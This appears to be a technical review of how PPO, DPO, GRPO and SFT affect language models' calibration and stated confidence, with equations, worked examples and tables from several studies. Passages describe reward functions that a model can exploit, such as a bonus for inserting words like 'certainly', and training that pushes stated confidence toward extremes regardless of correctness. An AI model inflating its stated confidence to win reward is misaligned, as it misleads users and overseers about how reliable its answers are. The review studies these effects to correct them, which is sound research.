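Leng and colleagues propose two ways to correct PPO. PPO-M changes the reward model. They took preference pairs from twelve public datasets, selecting pairs with a clear difference in quality where the data allowed it, and gave each reply a high and a low confidence score. Then they fine-tuned the existing reward model to minimize

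−log σ( R(preferred, high) − R(preferred, low) ) − log σ( R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high) ),

where R is the reward. The loss falls when high confidence earns more on preferred replies and less on rejected ones. The last step is PPO with the confidence request in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. After fine-tuning, the Llama reward model favored the high-confidence copy for 64% of preferred replies and 38% of rejected ones, compared with 97% and 94% before.

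PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how the reward is calculated. The training program removes the confidence score from the reply, gets a reward r̂ for the remaining text, and compares it with Δ, a running average of recent rewards. It then computes

r = r̂ + w (r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1, and w is 2. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer worth 2 earns 2.8 if the model states 0.9 and 1.2 if it states 0.1. For an answer worth 0, the same statements earn −0.8 and +0.8.

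The table averages the published results over the six question sets and both ways of asking.

| Training | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Llama accuracy | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC | Mistral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.387 | 0.560 | 54.9% | 0.369 | 0.560 | 58.5% |
| PPO | 0.355 | 0.562 | 59.2% | 0.369 | 0.548 | 59.5% |
| PPO with confidence requests | 0.403 | 0.522 | 58.8% | 0.373 | 0.545 | 59.6% |
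| PPO-M | 0.315 | 0.564 | 60.2% | 0.299 | 0.559 | 59.6% |
| PPO-C | 0.271 | 0.558 | 59.7% | 0.324 | 0.568 | 59.7% |

Both corrections reduced ECE without lowering accuracy, and Llama's scores on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, stayed close to those after ordinary PPO. AUROC hardly improved over the supervised models. The corrected models' stated confidence is lower, but it still separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. On GSM8K without written reasoning, where Llama gets about 10% right, ECE was still 0.80 after PPO-C.

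Leng and colleagues adapt PPO-M to DPO by adding its two confidence terms to the usual loss, with DPO's implicit reward in place of R. They call this CDPO and apply it to models already trained with DPO. As a control, they train the same models further with standard DPO on the same preference pairs. The Llama model here and the one used for PPO come from different supervised versions.

| Training | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Llama accuracy | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC | Mistral accuracy |
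|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.488 | 0.540 | 45.9% | 0.369 | 0.560 | 58.5% |
| DPO | 0.423 | 0.555 | 54.6% | 0.362 | 0.558 | 59.8% |
| More DPO | 0.418 | 0.559 | 54.4% | 0.283 | 0.575 | 61.1% |
| CDPO | 0.293 | 0.604 | 54.2% | 0.224 | 0.633 | 60.8% |

CDPO improved both ECE and AUROC, so its confidence scores also became more informative. In Mistral, more than half of the drop in ECE came from the extra preference data alone, while in Llama almost all of it came from the confidence terms.

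Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They find the direction in its internal activations that separates hedged from direct answers, and remove that component before the model computes the reward. This nearly eliminated the average penalty for hedging in all five models and left accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. A similar intervention on "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels had mixed results. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where the preference for confidence evidently carried useful information. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected rewards, so the effect on stated confidence is unknown.

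### The distribution of stated scores

The appendix to Leng and colleagues' paper charts the full distribution of scores. PPO-M shifted the scores slightly lower than ordinary PPO did, with fewer 10s and more scores in the lower categories. CDPO made a bigger difference, spreading the scores over more of the scale than DPO did. On TruthfulQA, the most common score was 10 after PPO and 9 after PPO-M. Replacing every 10 with a 9 would lower ECE by up to 0.1 without making the scores any better at identifying wrong answers, which may partly explain why PPO-M reduced ECE with so little effect on AUROC.

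Preference training therefore narrowed the spread of verbalized confidence in these models, and CDPO widened it again. The narrowing was not polarization, because the scores piled up only at the top. PPO-C could in principle cause polarization. Its reward is linear in stated confidence, so it is always highest when the model states 10 for an answer with above-average reward and 0 for one with below-average reward. The appendix charts do not cover PPO-C, so they cannot show whether this happened.

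### How much the bias explains

The supervised models were badly overconfident before any reward model influenced them. Llama's average stated confidence was probably around 0.94, while its accuracy was 55%. The biased reward widened this gap, drastically when the training prompts included a request for a score, but most of the gap existed before the reward was applied.

Overconfidence can also persist without a biased reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that a reward based only on correctness favors neither overconfidence nor underconfidence, because it does not depend on the stated confidence. A wrong answer given with confidence 10 gets the same reward as one given with confidence 2. Such a reward does not correct overconfidence left by earlier training, which is one way a model trained on checked answers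 can end up overconfident without a reward model.

A model's stated confidence can also change without changing its answer probabilities. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and is equally likely to write "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 3" after either one. Training then rewards the 9 enough to multiply its odds by ten. The model now writes 9 about 91% of the time, but the answer probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.4. If it had originally written 9 after 80% of its A answers and 20% of its B answers, the same reward would also have raised the probability of A to about 0.81. The size of this shift depends on how strongly the model's stated confidence was already associated with its answer.

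*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an even more superficial reward for GRPO. It includes a bonus of up to 0.5, based on how many terms from a list, such as "certainly" and "no doubt", appear in the reply. A model can get this bonus by inserting the terms, whatever its answer.

The bias toward confident statements is therefore a weak explanation for the GPT-4 plots, which show answer probabilities rather than stated confidence. Leng and colleagues examined token probabilities, but only for the digits in the confidence score. Comparing the answer probabilities of their PPO and PPO-M models on the same questions would show whether correcting the reward changes those probabilities as well as the stated confidence.

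## How DPO moves probability toward answers the model already favors

DPO can concentrate answer probability even when nothing in the preference data favors confident wording. The cause is its loss, which compares two replies and leaves out the rest of the distribution.

### A loss that depends only on the gap

For a prompt with a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, DPO minimizes

L = −log σ(m), where m = β [ ln( π(y⁺) / ref(y⁺) ) − ln( π(y⁻) / ref(y⁻) ) ].

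The margin m is the difference between the two replies' implicit rewards. Before training, π equals ref, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred reply by 5 and the rejected reply by 15. The preferred reply is now about 150 times less likely, yet m has risen to 1 and the loss has fallen to 0.31. Raising the preferred reply by 5 and lowering the rejected one by 5 would give the same loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore treats a growing margin as evidence that the model separates the two replies, but not as evidence of where the probability went.

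The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β (1 − σ(m)) [ ∇ ln π(y⁺) − ∇ ln π(y⁻) ].

Each DPO update pushes the probability of the preferred reply up and that of the rejected reply down, and this push weakens as the margin between the two replies grows. SFT only pushes up the probability of the reply it trains on.

The preferred reply's probability can fall without anything having gone wrong. Averaged over replies sampled from the reference model, ln(π/ref) equals minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is never positive. Such replies must therefore become less likely on average once the trained model differs from the reference model. *MaPPO* (2025) reports that Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, concluded from this that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of preferred replies. The argument is strongest when developers have first run SFT on those replies, because the reference model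 then imitates them. One cannot tell from this argument which text becomes more likely.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace the missing probability to the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores (logits) into probabilities. Each token's probability is the exponential of its logit, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. One gradient step of size η against token k changes the logits as follows:

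- the logit of k falls by η(1 − p(k));
- the logit of every other token j rises by ηp(j).

The downward push on k's logit approaches its maximum, η, as p(k) approaches zero. Every other logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so for any two other tokens i and j, the log-odds of i over j change by η(p(i) − p(j)). This shift favors the more likely token, so the update sharpens the distribution among tokens it did not target. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives an intuition for this: one way to make a token less probable is to increase the softmax denominator, and raising the largest logit does that fastest.

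Take four options with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and set η to 1. The table compares several single steps.

| Step | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 1.37 bits |
| Against option 4 | 0.687 | 0.254 | 0.054 | 0.005 | 1.14 bits |
| Against option 1 | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.095 | 0.022 | 1.49 bits |
| SFT toward option 4 | 0.485 | 0.327 | 0.109 | 0.079 | 1.67 bits |
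| SFT toward option 1 | 0.739 | 0.184 | 0.061 | 0.016 | 1.11 bits |

The step against option 4 lowers its probability by only 0.015 but raises option 1's by 0.087. The other 0.071 comes from options 2 and 3, which the update did not target. Four more steps against option 4 would raise option 1 to 0.97, although option 4's probability is already close to zero after the second.

SFT also sharpens the distribution when its target is the answer the model already favors, but flattens it when the target is an unlikely answer, so its effect depends on the data. Training against an unlikely answer raises the probability of the model's favorite, whichever answer that is.

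Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a softmax classifier with fixed input features, the penalized option always loses probability and the most likely of the other options always gains it. The other options all gain equally if every option starts out equally likely, but if one option dominates, all the rest lose probability. In a toy classifier with 50 classes, a training step that penalized a class with a probability of about 0.00001 raised the probability of the top class and heavily cut the probabilities of even the runners-up.

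### Why the upward push does not cancel it

DPO always pairs a downward push with an upward one, and at a single token the upward push removes the effect. If one update raises option 3 and lowers option 4 after the same preceding text, the terms proportional to p cancel. The probabilities become 0.533, 0.267, 0.193 and 0.007, so the favorite becomes less likely.

Ren accepts this objection, which Razin and colleagues had raised, but points out that two replies share the same preceding text only until they diverge. After "I think" and "I don't believe", the model is predicting in different contexts, so the upward and downward pushes cancel only partly. He tested this with a tiny model that predicted each of 16 tokens from the one before, using random sequences as preferred and rejected examples. Training on the preferred sequences alone flattened the predictions. Adding equally strong pushes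 against the rejected ones made the predictions noticeably more peaked. The upward pushes landed on many different tokens, while the side effects of the downward pushes kept adding probability to the same few tokens the model already favored.

### Tracking the probability in real models

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters. They drew 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic's human comparisons of assistant replies and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probability of the original replies, ChatGPT's paraphrases of them, and unrelated texts.

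They also needed to find where the probability lost by these texts had gone. At each position in the preferred reply, they kept the actual preceding words and recorded the probability of the token the model rated most likely to come next. These top tokens often don't form a sensible reply, but their log-probability measures how peaked the model's predictions are.

| Text | During SFT on preferred replies | During DPO |
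|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply | Rises throughout | Falls in the end, sometimes after an early rise |
| Paraphrases of it | Rise slightly, then fall | Fall faster than the preferred reply |
| Rejected reply | Rises slightly, then falls | Falls faster than its paraphrases |
| Preferred reply with its words shuffled | Falls | Falls much faster |
| Top token at each position | Rises | Rises faster |

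Over eight passes of DPO in one run, the log-probability of the top tokens rose from −113 to −63. In a 100-token reply, that would raise the typical top-token probability from 0.32 to 0.53. The log-probability of the preferred reply rose less during SFT, from −130 to −90.

This is good evidence of concentration, because the fall in the tracked replies alone would also fit the Kullback–Leibler argument. The shuffled text also supports it, because it resembles neither reply and no update targeted it. Running SFT for longer before DPO made the predictions more peaked and the rejected replies less likely, which made the later decline steeper, as the theory predicts. The analysis assumes that the relative influence of one training example on others stays roughly stable, and the models were small even for 2024.

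Some of the trained models also got stuck repeating phrases, such as thanks to the user. Ren and Sutherland suggest squeezing as a cause, because a model is less likely to stop repeating a phrase as more probability moves to its top token.

### Remedies aimed at the downward push

The simplest remedy is to make the rejected replies more likely before DPO begins. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both replies in each pair, then ordinary DPO. In Qwen1.5-1.8B, the top-token probability dropped at the start of DPO and ended lower than in the standard pipeline. The probabilities of the other tracked replies also fell more slowly than in the standard pipeline.

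The replies improved too. Before DPO, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, acting as judges, preferred the modified model's replies to the standard model's only 47% of the time, which is unsurprising after training on rejected text. After four passes of DPO, GPT-3.5 preferred them 69% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 60%. These comparisons left out degenerate replies, so they exclude any benefit from fewer loops. Ren warns against using this method when the rejected replies contain dangerous material, and suggests SFT on a variety of acceptable replies instead.

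Another option is to sample both replies from the model being trained. The rejected reply then usually has a fairly high probability under the model, so lowering that probability resembles the table's step against option 1, which spreads probability out. However, the new replies have to be judged somehow, which brings back the reward model that DPO was meant to avoid.

Several methods weaken the downward push directly. DPO already has some damping in the factor 1 − σ(m), but Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that it acts too late. With β at 0.1, the preferred reply must gain 22 units of log-probability on the rejected one before the factor falls to 0.1. They multiply the rejected reply's term in the margin by

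w = σ( (ℓ − floor) / τ ),

where ℓ is the rejected reply's average log-probability per token, and the floor and τ are settings. With a floor of −4 and τ of 1, a reply averaging −2 keeps 88% of its weight and one averaging −7 keeps 5%. *Gradient-Gated DPO* likewise weakens the gradient only where the rejected reply is already very unlikely.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that reads images as well as text. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, their method scored 74.6%, compared with 71.8% for SFT, 71.1% for DPO and 72.8% for GRPO, averaged over five runs. It also led on three image-captioning benchmarks. Part of the gain could come from a modified SFT stage that precedes DPO. The stated purpose of that stage is to keep rejected replies from becoming too unlikely, but the published formula penalizes them for being too likely. The weighting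 has stronger support, since it accounts for most of the improvement in the paper's ablations.

*MaPPO* uses outside estimates of quality in place of the model's probabilities. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, illustrates the reason with two replies that score 0.95 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard DPO treats the second reply as the loser, however good it is, while *MaPPO* pushes against it less strongly.

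### Negative rewards in reinforcement learning

GRPO also lowers the probability of some answers, since every wrong answer in a group with both right and wrong answers gets a negative advantage. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing therefore limits reinforcement learning too. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measured Pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. Pass@128 did not rise steadily with further training, whether they used 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 training questions.

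Pass@128 would also stall if the model had learned what it could from those questions, so this result does not establish squeezing as the cause. In theory, GRPO should also cause less squeezing because it samples from the model itself and so seldom penalizes a rare answer. For a single choice, and ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average update changes the logit of answer j in proportion to p(j) × (reward of j − average reward). If option 2 in the earlier example is the right answer, the logit of option 1 falls by 0.18 and that of option 2 rises by 0.21. The average update therefore lowers the probability of a wrong answer that the model favors. Squeezing could still arise from small groups of samples, or from updates on one prompt that affect another.

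*ReCo* (2026) attributes more of this effect to updates that raise a token's probability. In GRPO, a token that has become more probable since it was sampled gets a larger gradient, so tokens favored early can keep gaining probability. *ReCo* adds that updating a very unlikely token has little effect on later diversity because its probability stays small either way. That is true of the token's own probability, but the step against option 4 shows that the probabilities of other tokens can change much more.

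Huo and colleagues' remedy alternates GRPO with phases in which the model is trained to imitate a selection of its own earlier answers, favoring unlikely ones. On BRUMO, a set of 30 competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's Pass@128 was 63.3% with this method and 53.3% with GRPO alone, a difference of three problems.

Removing the downward pushes altogether can reduce accuracy. Ren reports that GRPO raised the probability of correct answers less than training on correct answers alone did, partly because wrong answers often contain correct steps, which GRPO penalizes along with the mistake. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% on five mathematics benchmarks when trained on correct answers alone, against 41.1% with GRPO. Reducing the penalty only on tokens that resemble those in correct answers gave 41.9%, and improved the average by 0.8 to 2.4 points across five combinations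 of model and training data.

### When concentration harms calibration

At a single choice, squeezing raises the probability of the model's favorite answer without changing which answer it ranks highest. Whether this harms calibration depends on how often the favorite is right. For example, if many questions start with the distribution in the table, five steps against option 4 raise the favorite's probability from 0.60 to 0.97 on each. If the favorites are right 60% of the time, the model was calibrated before those steps and is overconfident by 0.37 after them. If they are right 97% of the time, the steps corrected a model that was underconfident by 0.37.

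Samples agree more often in both cases. The chance that ten samples all give the model's favored answer rises from under 1% to about 75%, so all ten often agree even when that answer is wrong. This change can be hard to see in pairwise preference confidence, which tends to rise with the margin on the training pairs even while both replies lose probability.

The effect also differs between prompts. When the four options start at probabilities of 0.48, 0.46, 0.04 and 0.02, the same five steps raise the favorite only to 0.57, because the log-odds between the top two options shift by the small difference in their probabilities. The gap between the favorites on the two prompts grows from 0.12 to 0.40. Squeezing can therefore widen the spread of answer probability across prompts at first, then narrow it as most favorites approach 1.

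Ren and Sutherland showed that DPO concentrates probability, but they measured this on chat replies, most of which have no single correct answer. Calculating DPO's effect on ECE requires questions with known answers.

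## SFT, GRPO and DPO trained on the same data

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, separately with SFT, GRPO and DPO for 1,600 steps each, then tested each version on questions with known answers. The training data covered seven tasks: yes/no reading questions (BoolQ), CommonsenseQA, sentence completion (HellaSwag), sorting news by topic (AG News), GSM8K math problems, and TriviaQA with and without retrieved documents.

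Confidence here is Xie and colleagues' normalized answer probability. On the first four tasks, it is the probability of the option the model chose. On the other three, a follow-up prompt asks the model whether its answer is correct, and confidence is the probability of "Yes".

All three methods also trained the model on this yes/no question, using a mix of its own right and wrong answers. SFT trained the model to imitate the correct verdict, GRPO gave that verdict a reward of 1, and DPO trained the model to prefer it to the opposite verdict.

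For the math and trivia answers, SFT used correct solutions sampled from the model itself. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was 92.5% before SFT, 83.1% after SFT on the dataset's original solutions, and 94.6% after SFT on the model's own solutions.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
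| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

These are averages over the seven tasks, and SFT improved both ECE and AUROC on every task. SFT did more than undo a uniform sharpening. Changing the temperature could also have lowered ECE, but it cannot reorder the confidence values on a yes/no question, so it could not have raised AUROC from 0.829 to 0.908 on TriviaQA without documents.

### Confidence that jumps from 0 to 1

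Xie and colleagues sorted the answers to each task by confidence and split them into ten equal groups. The table shows average confidence, with accuracy in brackets, for six of the groups on TriviaQA without documents.

| Group, from least confident | Original | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.00 (21%) | 0.17 (8%) | 0.00 (14%) | 0.00 (16%) |
| 4th | 0.98 (34%) | 0.31 (23%) | 0.00 (30%) | 0.00 (27%) |
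| 5th | 1.00 (45%) | 0.46 (44%) | 0.01 (44%) | 0.29 (42%) |
| 6th | 1.00 (59%) | 0.64 (64%) | 0.96 (67%) | 1.00 (62%) |
| 8th | 1.00 (82%) | 0.86 (91%) | 1.00 (89%) | 1.00 (87%) |
| 10th | 1.00 (94%) | 0.94 (98%) | 1.00 (96%) | 1.00 (88%) |

After SFT, confidence rises gradually with accuracy. In the other three models, confidence jumps from near 0 to near 1, which is polarization in the strict sense. GRPO and DPO keep the jump but move it to the point where accuracy crosses 50%.

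Their training objectives predict a jump at exactly that point. Suppose the model can tell only that an answer is right with probability p, and it replies "Yes" with probability q. GRPO's expected reward is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q.

This is linear in q, so the reward is highest at q = 1 when p is above one half and at q = 0 when p is below it. GRPO's reference-model penalty had a weight of 0.001, which is too small to change this. SFT's expected loss, by contrast, is lowest at q = p.

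DPO also has its jump at one half. Its loss is lowest when σ(m) = p, and for a one-token reply m is β times the change in the log-odds of "Yes". The loss is therefore lowest when the log-odds change by ln(p/(1 − p))/β. With the β of 0.05 used here, that change multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 3,300 for an answer that is right 60% of the time.

The arithmetic suggests that the jumps come specifically from an all-or-nothing reward for a yes/no verdict, whereas Xie and colleagues attribute them to reward exploitation in general. Reinforcement learning with a different reward would have a different optimum.

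After DPO, confidence on this task was polarized but not too high on average. It averaged 0.53 and accuracy was 53%, but ECE was 0.172 because so many individual values were at the extremes. The standard deviation of the ten group averages was 0.43 in the original model, 0.49 after GRPO and 0.31 after SFT. AUROC improved after both GRPO and SFT, so the direction of the change in spread did not indicate whether confidence had become more informative.

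On the four multiple-choice tasks, the confidence values cluster only near 1. On BoolQ, nine of the original model's ten groups have an average confidence of 1.000 to three decimal places, although their accuracy ranges from 65% to nearly 100%. Ranking the answers by confidence still helps separate correct answers from wrong ones, but the differences are in later decimal places. A model can therefore have an AUROC of 0.817 even when its confidence values all look the same.

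### What polarization costs a retrieval system

The original model's accuracy on TriviaQA rises from 54% to 73% when it has documents to read. Retrieval takes time and money, so Xie and colleagues built a system that retrieves documents only when the yes/no confidence in the first answer falls below a threshold. The model then answers again, and the system keeps the answer with the higher confidence.

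| Threshold | Original: questions with retrieval | Original: accuracy gain | SFT: questions with retrieval | SFT: accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.5% | 7.9 points | – | – |
| 0.10 | 25.0% | 9.1 points | 1.6% | 0.8 points |
| 0.20 | – | – | 19.4% | 8.3 points |
| 0.70 | 29.0% | 10.2 points | 57.6% | 18.8 points |
| 0.90 | 30.6% | 10.6 points | 83.5% | 19.7 points |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 17.8 points | 100% | 19.8 points |

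The share of questions with retrieval is the share with confidence below the threshold, so this table also measures polarization. In the original model, 25% of confidence values were below 0.1 and 69% were above 0.9, leaving less than 6% in between. After SFT, 82% were between 0.1 and 0.9.

With the original model, no threshold in the table leads to retrieval on about half the questions. With the SFT model, a threshold of 0.7 leads to retrieval on 58% of questions and achieves 95% of the possible gain.

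The drawback is mostly this loss of control. When each system retrieved documents for about a fifth of the questions, the gains were close, at 7.9 and 8.3 points. An operator could probably recover much of the control by ranking the questions by confidence and retrieving for the lowest half, because accuracy still climbs from 45% to 94% across the six groups whose confidence rounds to 1.000. Xie and colleagues tested only fixed thresholds, and only with the original and SFT models.

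### Did reinforcement learning degrade calibration?

GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE relative to the starting model, and GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged, so Xie and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods "degraded confidence reliability" is mostly wrong by that comparison. DPO lowered average AUROC, but nearly all of the decline comes from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks went from 0.812 to 0.811. The DPO pairs for GSM8K matched a correct solution with an empty string, so they contained no wrong solutions to learn from.

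GRPO did sharpen the model's confidence on the four multiple-choice tasks, although confidence had very little room to rise. The average went from 0.985 to 0.994, which cut the probability left for the other options by more than half. Accuracy rose by more, from 82.0% to 85.5%, so ECE fell. DPO's average confidence also ended at 0.994. SFT lowered average confidence to 0.882, and its accuracy was 88.7%.

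GRPO probably failed to repair the overconfidence partly because its samples seldom disagreed. If the model puts 0.999 on a wrong option, all eight samples for that prompt will agree more than 99% of the time. With no disagreement to learn from, GRPO leaves the error uncorrected. SFT's loss, by contrast, is largest on questions the model gets confidently wrong. GRPO's reference-model penalty also pulls the model back toward its overconfident starting point.

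The wider claim, that reinforcement learning had made the starting model overconfident, is an inference. Xie and colleagues say that GRPO was the last step in training Qwen3 models. But the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a four-stage process for the largest models and a different one for the small models, including the 4-billion-parameter one. The small models were trained, with less compute, to match a larger model's output probabilities. The starting model here was a later version, and Qwen's model card for a compressed copy of it lists its training only as "Pretraining & Post-training". Its sharp probabilities may have come from imitating a larger model rather than from reinforcement learning.

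Another model in the same paper doesn't fit the general rule well. Xie and colleagues assume that nearly all modern models finish with reinforcement learning, but GLM-4 9B, a Chinese open model, had an average ECE of only 0.041 on the four multiple-choice tasks without any extra training. On the other three tasks, which used yes/no confidence, its average ECE was much worse, at 0.205.

The repair by SFT is the solid result, but it was tested only on the seven types of question that SFT had trained on directly, so the test doesn't show whether it carries over to other tasks. The comparison between methods was also not fully equal, because DPO ran at half the learning rate of SFT and GRPO.

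Yaldiz and colleagues also found that SFT improved calibration, reducing ECE to about 7% on CommonsenseQA and 4% on a content-moderation task, with improvements on data unlike the training set as well. GRPO improved calibration less, mostly by raising accuracy, although their GRPO model reasoned before deciding and their SFT model did not. Xiao and colleagues restored calibration in open models after DPO by fine-tuning them further, adding a calibration term to the loss where needed.

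The ranking of the methods can reverse depending on when confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same set of math problems with several methods. Before any reasoning, GRPO's confidence had an AUROC of 0.320, worse than chance and well below SFT's 0.526. But once the reasoning was complete, GRPO's confidence was the most useful for choosing among answers.

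### Following one model through every stage

Xie and colleagues could not show how confidence changes from the pretrained model onward, but a series of released checkpoints can. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's pretrained model and the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. They used 22,267 trivia questions and counted an answer as near-certain when the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

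| Stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

In a calibrated model, no more than about 5% of near-certain answers should be wrong. Only the pretrained model meets that standard. SFT doubled the share of near-certain answers that were wrong, DPO raised it by the same amount again, and RLVR raised it least. Answers stayed at around three tokens throughout, so length does not explain the trend.

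Answer length does distort the results for a second chain of models, from Mistral-7B to a chat model called Zephyr. SFT made the answers three to four times as long, and the number of near-certain errors fell from 186 to 13. After DPO, it rose to 655.

Each stage of Tulu 3 used different data and started from the previous stage's model, so the table doesn't show how the three methods rank in general. The paper's figures also need some caution because one table gives Mistral-7B Instruct an overall accuracy of 41.6%, while another gives 38.2% and 59.6% on the two question sets, which would average 47.6%.

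Huang and colleagues also compared pretrained and finished models with and without the chat format. They attribute most of the rise in near-certain errors to the changed weights, but judging by their counts, the chat format seems to account for most of it in two of the three models. Giving the finished model the same bare prompt as the pretrained one removed about half of the increase in Mistral-7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama 3 8B. Even with the bare prompt, the finished models made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as the pretrained ones.

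Longer DPO training made Mistral-7B Instruct less calibrated and less accurate. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, ECE rose from 0.28 after the first pass through the data to 0.41 after the tenth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. Capping the margin, so that a pair stops affecting training once the model separates its two replies widely enough, held accuracy at 47.6%, but ECE still reached 0.36. Xie and colleagues' DPO run did not complete one pass, which may partly explain why it seems so harmless.

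### When SFT makes confidence worse

SFT repaired the calibration of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which was badly overconfident, but damaged that of the pretrained Llama, which was already well calibrated. Qwen was trained for about one and a half passes on labels from the same tasks as the test, while Llama was trained on a broad mixture of some 940,000 examples. A model can match the probabilities in such a mixture and still be poorly calibrated on trivia questions. The damage that Zhu and colleagues found after training LLaMA-7B on Alpaca fits this pattern.

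Worse calibration is also the more common outcome of general instruction tuning. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, report that calibration became significantly worse after instruction tuning in a range of open models. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the same result in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

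*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found mixed effects of SFT across 216 combinations of six models, three tasks (translation into Afrikaans, reading comprehension and GSM8K) and twelve confidence scores. After SFT, 112 combinations got worse, 43 of them significantly, and 104 got better, 47 significantly. The paper measured how well each score ranks answers by quality, using a ratio that is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one, rather than ECE or AUROC.

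The near-even split is weak evidence about SFT's effect because some of the twelve scores, such as entropy, go up when a model is less sure, and the study did not reverse their sign. For BART, a small older model, SFT raised the ratio for average token probability by 0.63 on the reading task and lowered the ratio for average token entropy by 0.64. Both changes reflect the same improvement, but the first counts as better and the second as worse. Pairs like this push the total toward an even split whatever SFT does. By average token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were on GSM8K.

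The study's answer-by-answer comparison, which follows each test question from the end of the first pass to the end of training, is better evidence of harm. For Llama 3.1 8B on the reading task, 51% of answers became more probable while their quality fell, and only 12% became less probable while their quality rose. In the other 17 combinations, 30% or less of answers became more probable while their quality fell. On some tasks, token probability was also slightly higher for questions that resembled the training data, although this resemblance is little indication of whether an answer is right.

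Label smoothing can limit the damage by mixing each training target with a uniform distribution. With four options and a mixing rate of 0.1, the target for the right option drops from 1 to 0.925 and the others rise from 0 to 0.025, so complete certainty no longer minimizes the loss. Huang, Lu and Zeng found that this helped preserve calibration during SFT. It helped much less in some settings, which they link to the size of a model's internal layers and vocabulary.

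## Confidence read off after a chain of reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a trace or a chain of thought, before it answers, so its answer probability depends on the trace as well as the question. The trace has usually stated the answer already, so the final token mostly repeats it and has a probability close to 1 whether or not the answer is right.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tracked confidence within individual reasoning traces by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the probability of the verdict at that point. When one model checked a harmless message, its probability for "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% over the course of its reasoning. Averaged over all the false alarms, the probability of the wrong verdict rose steadily toward certainty.

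Models often reach their final answer long before they stop reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that in five reasoning models, 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its final answer.

The best evidence for copying comes from *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026), which studied models that answer questions about images. The study took 3,900 reasoning traces that mentioned the model's final answer, masked every mention, and recomputed the probability of that answer. It then scored how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.141 with the trace intact and 0.475 with the answer masked, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

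### Averaging over traces

For a question q, an answer y and a trace r,

P(y | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(y | r, q),

where the sum runs over every trace the model could write. The probability of an answer given the question is therefore an average, over traces, of its probability given the question and the trace. Reading the final token after one trace gives only one of the values in that average.

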